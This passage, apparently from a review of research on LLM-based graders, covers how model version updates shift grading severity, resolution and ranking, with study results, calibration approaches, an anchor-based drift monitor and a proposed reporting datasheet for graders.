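|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
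| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would plausibly produce, but they had no consistent direction. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. If a school graded one year group with Sonnet 4.5 and an equally able one with Sonnet 4.6, the second group would appear to have done 133 points worse, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores.

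Sunkavalli predicted that updates would change severity but not agreement with humans. This was wrong, because kappa, which measures that agreement, clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Kappa is still a poor way to detect changes in severity, because it ignores the direction of an offset. Kappa hardly changed for the Llama pair, even though the grader went from lenient to harsh.

Amazon's cloud platform hosted all these models, and some model names were aliases that the provider could point to a different version. The shifts may therefore reflect changes in the hosting software as well as in the models.

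### Three pairs with frozen weights

Zhang and Yang removed that uncertainty by using open-weight models and fixing the revision of each. They also fixed the prompts and analysis plan for each stage before generating any scores. The graders scored 348 research proposals derived from machine learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had already scored soundness and identified flaws. Forty-eight of these formed an anchor set of 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary proposals.

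The table gives the shifts in units of the scores' standard deviation. Its last two columns use Kendall's tau to compare two rankings of the same proposals, made either by different versions of the grader or by two runs of one version.

| Old and new version | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Tau between versions | Tau between two runs (old, new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B to 3.6 27B | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 |
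| Gemma 3 27B to 4 31B | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 |

Qwen's shift towards leniency was almost the same on both sets. Gemma's shift was much smaller outside the anchor set, and the interval there included zero, so Gemma's average severity may not have changed. But the two Gemma versions agreed much less on how to rank the proposals than two runs of either version did.

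The new Mistral version almost stopped distinguishing between proposals, giving 93% of 300 the same score, although its average suggests a more lenient grader. The gap between its average scores for sound and flawed anchors fell from 0.73 to 0.24 standard deviations. The same gap grew from 1.88 to 3.17 for Qwen and from 1.00 to 3.92 for Gemma. Scores from a new version may therefore not be comparable with the old version's, even when the new version is a better grader.

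Zhang and Yang also report that 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced by others when Mistral was updated. That figure is fragile because so many proposals tied that membership of the top 30% depends largely on how the software breaks ties. In a later analysis in the same paper, they estimate turnover for the three pairs at between 34% and 52%.

The new version of Mistral failed only in the scores it gave. It wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of its scores. The same version did spread its scores on a set of 48 code reviews, where the most common score made up only 31% of the total, but it was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor. Qwen, which had shifted clearly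 on the proposals, showed no detectable shift on the code reviews. A version check therefore has to use the team's own prompt and the kind of output the team grades.

Zhang and Yang tested whether the gap between versions arose because the newer ones knew more about the research. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes about each proposal. The gap shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and notes with irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. The factual notes touched on only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found, so notes written by experts might have done more.

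### Origin, order and resolution

Each part of the earlier score model can change separately, and Zhang and Yang match each change to a diagnosis and an action. They recommend checking in the order shown.

| Diagnosis | What changed | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | The response curve has become nearly flat | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold the new version |
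| Order | The criteria have different weights | Tau between versions is lower than tau between two runs of either version | Rescore the old outputs, or keep the old version |
| Origin | The offset has moved | The versions disagree on pass or fail for more than 10% of anchors | Calibrate |

Checking resolution comes before calibration because calibration would hide poor resolution. Adding a constant to Mistral's scores could correct their average while leaving nearly all the proposals tied.

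The test for order is less decisive than it appears in the table. Qwen's tau between versions was 0.61, below both of its run-to-run values, so applying the rule literally would mean rescoring. Zhang and Yang nevertheless treat the Qwen update as mainly a change of origin and calibrate the scores. The size of the disagreement is more informative than whether it exists. The update changed 12% of the top proposals for Qwen and 35% for Gemma, beyond the turnover that repeated runs would cause.

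The written justifications also suggest some overlap between the old and new versions' diagnoses. Another language model compared the two versions' justifications for proposals whose score had moved by at least a point. It found that the assessment was the same and only the score differed in 46% of cases for Qwen, but in only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, the two versions had found different defects. Nobody checked the model's classifications against human judgement.

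### Why one map fails for individual outputs

Zhang and Yang found that converting old scores to the new version's scale with one formula removed little of the scatter in the score changes. They fitted the best straight line to the full pool of proposals, which reduced the standard deviation from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen (7%) and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma (3%).

For Qwen, most of that scatter was noise. The score changes from one pair of runs correlated at only 0.25 with those from another pair, so no map could have predicted much of them. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so the new version reliably raised some proposals' scores and lowered others in ways the old scores didn't predict.

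Gemma's changes also depended on proposal quality. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third, and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. These shifts nearly cancel in the average, and adding a constant to every score can't correct them because they go in opposite directions.

A reversal of this kind can happen without any change in order. If an old grader gives three answers 5, 6 and 7 and a new one gives them 4, 6 and 8, the new grader is stricter on the weakest and more lenient on the strongest, but the order is the same and a straight line converts one set of scores into the other exactly. The other two results are the evidence against a single map between the two Gemma versions' scores. A fitted line, which can stretch the scale, removed only 3% of the scatter, and the two versions'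 rankings differed by much more than noise. Shortening the proposals or removing their rhetoric didn't change the gap between versions, so the new version was probably responding differently to their content.

A poorly chosen anchor set can make even the average hard to correct. The old Gemma version scored the anchors only between 6 and 8, and a line fitted to 24 of them had a slope of 2.5. Applying that line to other proposals increased the average gap between versions from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. When Zhang and Yang instead fitted lines to random sets of 80 proposals from the pool, the typical line removed 81% of the average gap for Qwen and 25% for Gemma.

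### Where calibration helped

Calibration is more useful when a team needs only a cut score. Zhang and Yang fixed their thresholds for resolution and origin, then tried their checks on a later pair of dated OpenAI releases, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors and still separated sound from flawed proposals well. The two versions' scores put an anchor on opposite sides of a cut score of 6 in 12.5% of cases, so calibration was the recommended step under the rule.

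On 220 other proposals, the shift was larger (0.73 standard deviations) and the two versions disagreed on 33% of pass/fail decisions. Mapping GPT-5.4's scores to GPT-5.5's with isotonic regression fitted on the anchors cut the disagreement to 19%. The researchers calculated this reduction after completing their planned analysis, which tested whether calibration would improve the choice of the top 30%. Calibration didn't improve that choice, because an increasing map can't change a ranking.

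Calibration can help with ranking when a team rescores only some outputs and has to compare them with old scores for the rest. With Qwen, the task was to find the proposals that the new version would score in its top 30%, without having it rescore them all. Calibrating the old scores raised F1, which falls with both wrong inclusions and omissions, from 0.777 to 0.833. Rescoring 80 to 150 proposals and estimating the rest with a statistical model raised it to between 0.90 and 0.94.

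Switching from DeepSeek's V4 Flash to its larger V4 Pro made the grader 0.42 standard deviations more lenient on the anchors. The rule again recommended calibrating, but Zhang and Yang did not test whether calibration would have helped on other proposals.

The study offers its thresholds as a proposal. They were chosen by convention and written down after much of the data had been seen, and only the OpenAI and DeepSeek pairs test them independently. Neither pair tested the threshold for rank order. About 24 anchors were enough to diagnose Qwen and Gemma reliably, if the set included both sound and flawed proposals. A result near a threshold, such as GPT-5.5's 12.5% disagreement against a limit of 10%, needs a larger sample. The rule also has not been field-tested on a switch between model families, which is often a bigger change. Across twelve such switches in the study, the median tau was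 0.30, and between 40% and 77% of the top proposals changed.

### Newer graders aren't always more accurate

Teams usually accept this disruption because they expect the new grader to be better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tests that expectation on four datasets with human or reference verdicts. It compares neighbouring sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

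Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B clearly improved accuracy, and only on two of the datasets. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead graders, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. The MiniMax updates changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On one dataset, Qwen3 32B was slightly less accurate than the 1.7B model (77% against 78%).

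Several hundred comparisons can easily miss a small improvement, so the MiniMax releases may not have been equally good. The study better supports checking an upgrade on the task it will be used for, since no grader was the most accurate on all four datasets.

### Did the system change or the grader?

Teams that grade a live product need to know whether the product or the grader has changed, and the provider often doesn't announce a change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) runs two monitors at once. One checks the scores of new outputs for a decline. The other has the current grader rescore fixed anchors that people have already scored. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the grader, its prompt or the software around it.

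The anchor monitor works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and, after each anchor, multiplies the stake by

$$1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)$$

$g_i$ is the grader's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $q_0$ is its average before monitoring began. The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier results. If the grader becomes harsher, $g_i$ tends to fall below $q_0$ and the stake grows. A second series of bets with the opposite sign tests whether the grader has become more lenient.

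If nothing has changed, the stake has an expected multiplier of 1 at every step, so the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however long the monitoring lasts. Li allows a 10% risk of a false alarm across ten stakes, one for each direction of each of the five criteria, so the alarm sounds when any stake reaches 100.

Detecting a change doesn't strictly require human scores, because they appear in both $g_i$ and $q_0$ and cancel on average. The monitor in effect compares the grader's new scores with its old ones. Human scores become necessary when the team recalibrates.

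Li's rule attributes the change in scores to the grader if the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm, or within a set number of outputs after it. The waiting period is needed because a harsher grader also lowers the product's scores, which may set off the product alarm first.

Li used real scores for chatbot answers and for summaries to simulate streams of 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300. The grader rescored one of 200 anchors after every five outputs.

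- **A new model.** Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores slightly, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor caught this in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and 50 of 60 with summaries. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 outputs, it caught 4 of 60 in each case.
- **A stricter prompt.** With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the rule correctly blamed the grader in 110 of 120 runs with chatbot answers and in all 120 with summaries.

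The stricter prompt is the harder test of attribution because the product monitor detects only declines, which a more lenient grader could hardly have triggered.

Having too few anchors can lead to a wrong diagnosis, which can be worse than a missed alarm. Another test on the chatbot answers used the smaller anchor set and artificially lowered the grader's scores. The rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the product monitor gathered evidence faster than the anchor monitor.

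The product may have become worse even when the rule flags a change in the grader. This was true in half of the runs with the stricter prompt, where the rule flagged only the grader change. The team would have to correct the scores and then check the product again.

### A monitoring procedure

Most teams can start with something simpler than a continuous monitor:

1. **Pin the version.** Use a dated release instead of a name such as "latest", and store the prompt, scale, settings and the code that reads the score. This reduces the risk of silent changes but can't remove it, because a provider may still alter the hosting software.
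2. **Score an anchor set now.** Have the current grader score the anchors several times and save every result. Repeated runs show how much the scores and rankings vary when nothing has changed.
3. **Rescore the anchors.** Do this on a schedule, and before any planned switch of version.
4. **Test for a change.** Run a paired test on the average, and also check the ranking and the share of identical scores.
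5. **Recalibrate or rescore.** If only the severity moved, fit a new map for the new version. If the order changed, have one version score everything that the team wants to compare. If the scores have collapsed onto one or two values, keep the old version or change the prompt.

The second step has to be done well before the old version is withdrawn. After the provider cut off Claude Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study, nobody in the study could have used it to score anything new.

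The paired test uses the difference $d$ between each anchor's new and old scores. With $m$ anchors, an average difference of $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of $s_d$,

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt m}$$

Each anchor is compared with itself, so differences in quality between anchors do not affect the comparison. Sunkavalli estimated how often such tests would detect the five shifts, averaging three calls per essay for each version.

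| Test | Shift to detect | Anchor essays | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test on scores | 45 to 133 points (four pairs) | 20 | at least 86% |
| Paired test on scores | 19 points (Opus) | 100 | 99% |
| Change in weighted kappa | 133 points (Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6) | 20 | 77% |
| Change in weighted kappa | 133 points (Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6) | 50 | 93% |

The paired test needs fewer essays than kappa and also shows the direction and size of the shift. For other shifts, the number of anchors that gives an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

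$$m \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest shift that matters. If the differences have a standard deviation of 60 points, detecting a 20-point shift takes about 70 essays, while a 60-point shift takes about ten. The standard deviations in Sunkavalli's five pairs ranged from 47 to 104.

A paired test at the 5% level suits a single planned switch. If a team ran it every week, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%. Li found a similar problem with the common practice of repeating a z-test after every new anchor score. When nothing had changed, this raised false alarms in 75% of chatbot streams and 67% of summary streams. A team that tests often needs a much stricter significance level or a method designed for repeated testing, such as the betting test.

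If a test finds that scores shifted between grader versions, calibrating each version separately can correct the trend. For the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, Sunkavalli found that calibration on 100 essays reduced a false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average. In any single use, the remaining error would usually be within 13 points, so a real improvement of 10 points would still be hard to detect across the version change.

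The choice of anchors affects what the test can show. Zhang and Yang's constructed set overstated Gemma's shift and understated GPT-5.5's. A deliberate mix of good and bad outputs helps detect a collapse in resolution, while a random sample of the team's own outputs gives a better estimate of the shift. A team can include both in its anchor set and analyse them separately.

### What to report about a grader

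Readers can't make any of these checks if a report says only that "GPT" or "Claude" graded the outputs. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) propose a datasheet for graders that compare two answers. Dark current in a light sensor is the small current it produces even in darkness. In a grader, it is the rate at which the grader picks one of two blank or identical answers when it could have declared a tie.

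The datasheet also covers the grader's dark current, which is how often it prefers one of two equally good answers, and whether that preference follows the answer or its position in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B had a dark current of 67%, while Qwen2.5 32B had none. To measure sensitivity, Usami and colleagues wrote answers containing between zero and five required elements and recorded how often the grader chose the more complete one.

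Results like these depend on the prompt as well as the model. With Qwen2.5 32B, a stricter instruction about ties reduced false preferences between equally good answers from 26% to zero. When the answers differed by one element, it also reduced correct choices from 94% to 50%, because the grader called the other half of these pairs ties.

The datasheet omits severity because pairwise verdicts don't have any. Yang and colleagues add items about the surrounding software, including how many replies it could read and what it did with the rest. These details can matter a great deal after a change of model. In a later test by Usami and colleagues, the software rejected 211 of 612 replies from one model because the model had wrapped its answers in formatting marks.

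For graders that give scores, a useful record would combine these items with the measurements needed to compare severity:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Identity | Exact model version, provider and dates of grading |
| Procedure | Full prompt, scale, temperature and number of calls per output |
| Missing scores | Number of unreadable replies and how the software handled them |
| Severity | Average signed difference from a named human reference, with an interval |
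| Use of the scale | Standard deviation and the share of outputs with the most common score |
| Order | Rank correlation with human scores and between repeated runs |
| Corrections | Any calibration map, the anchors behind it and the error on new outputs |
| Changes | Date of the last anchor check and any switch of version |

The severity entry needs to include how severity was measured. "Grader A is 1.8 points lenient" is hard to use on its own. A later team can repeat the comparison if the entry reads "In May, using this prompt, Grader A scored 100 randomly chosen answers 1.8 points higher than two trained readers did."
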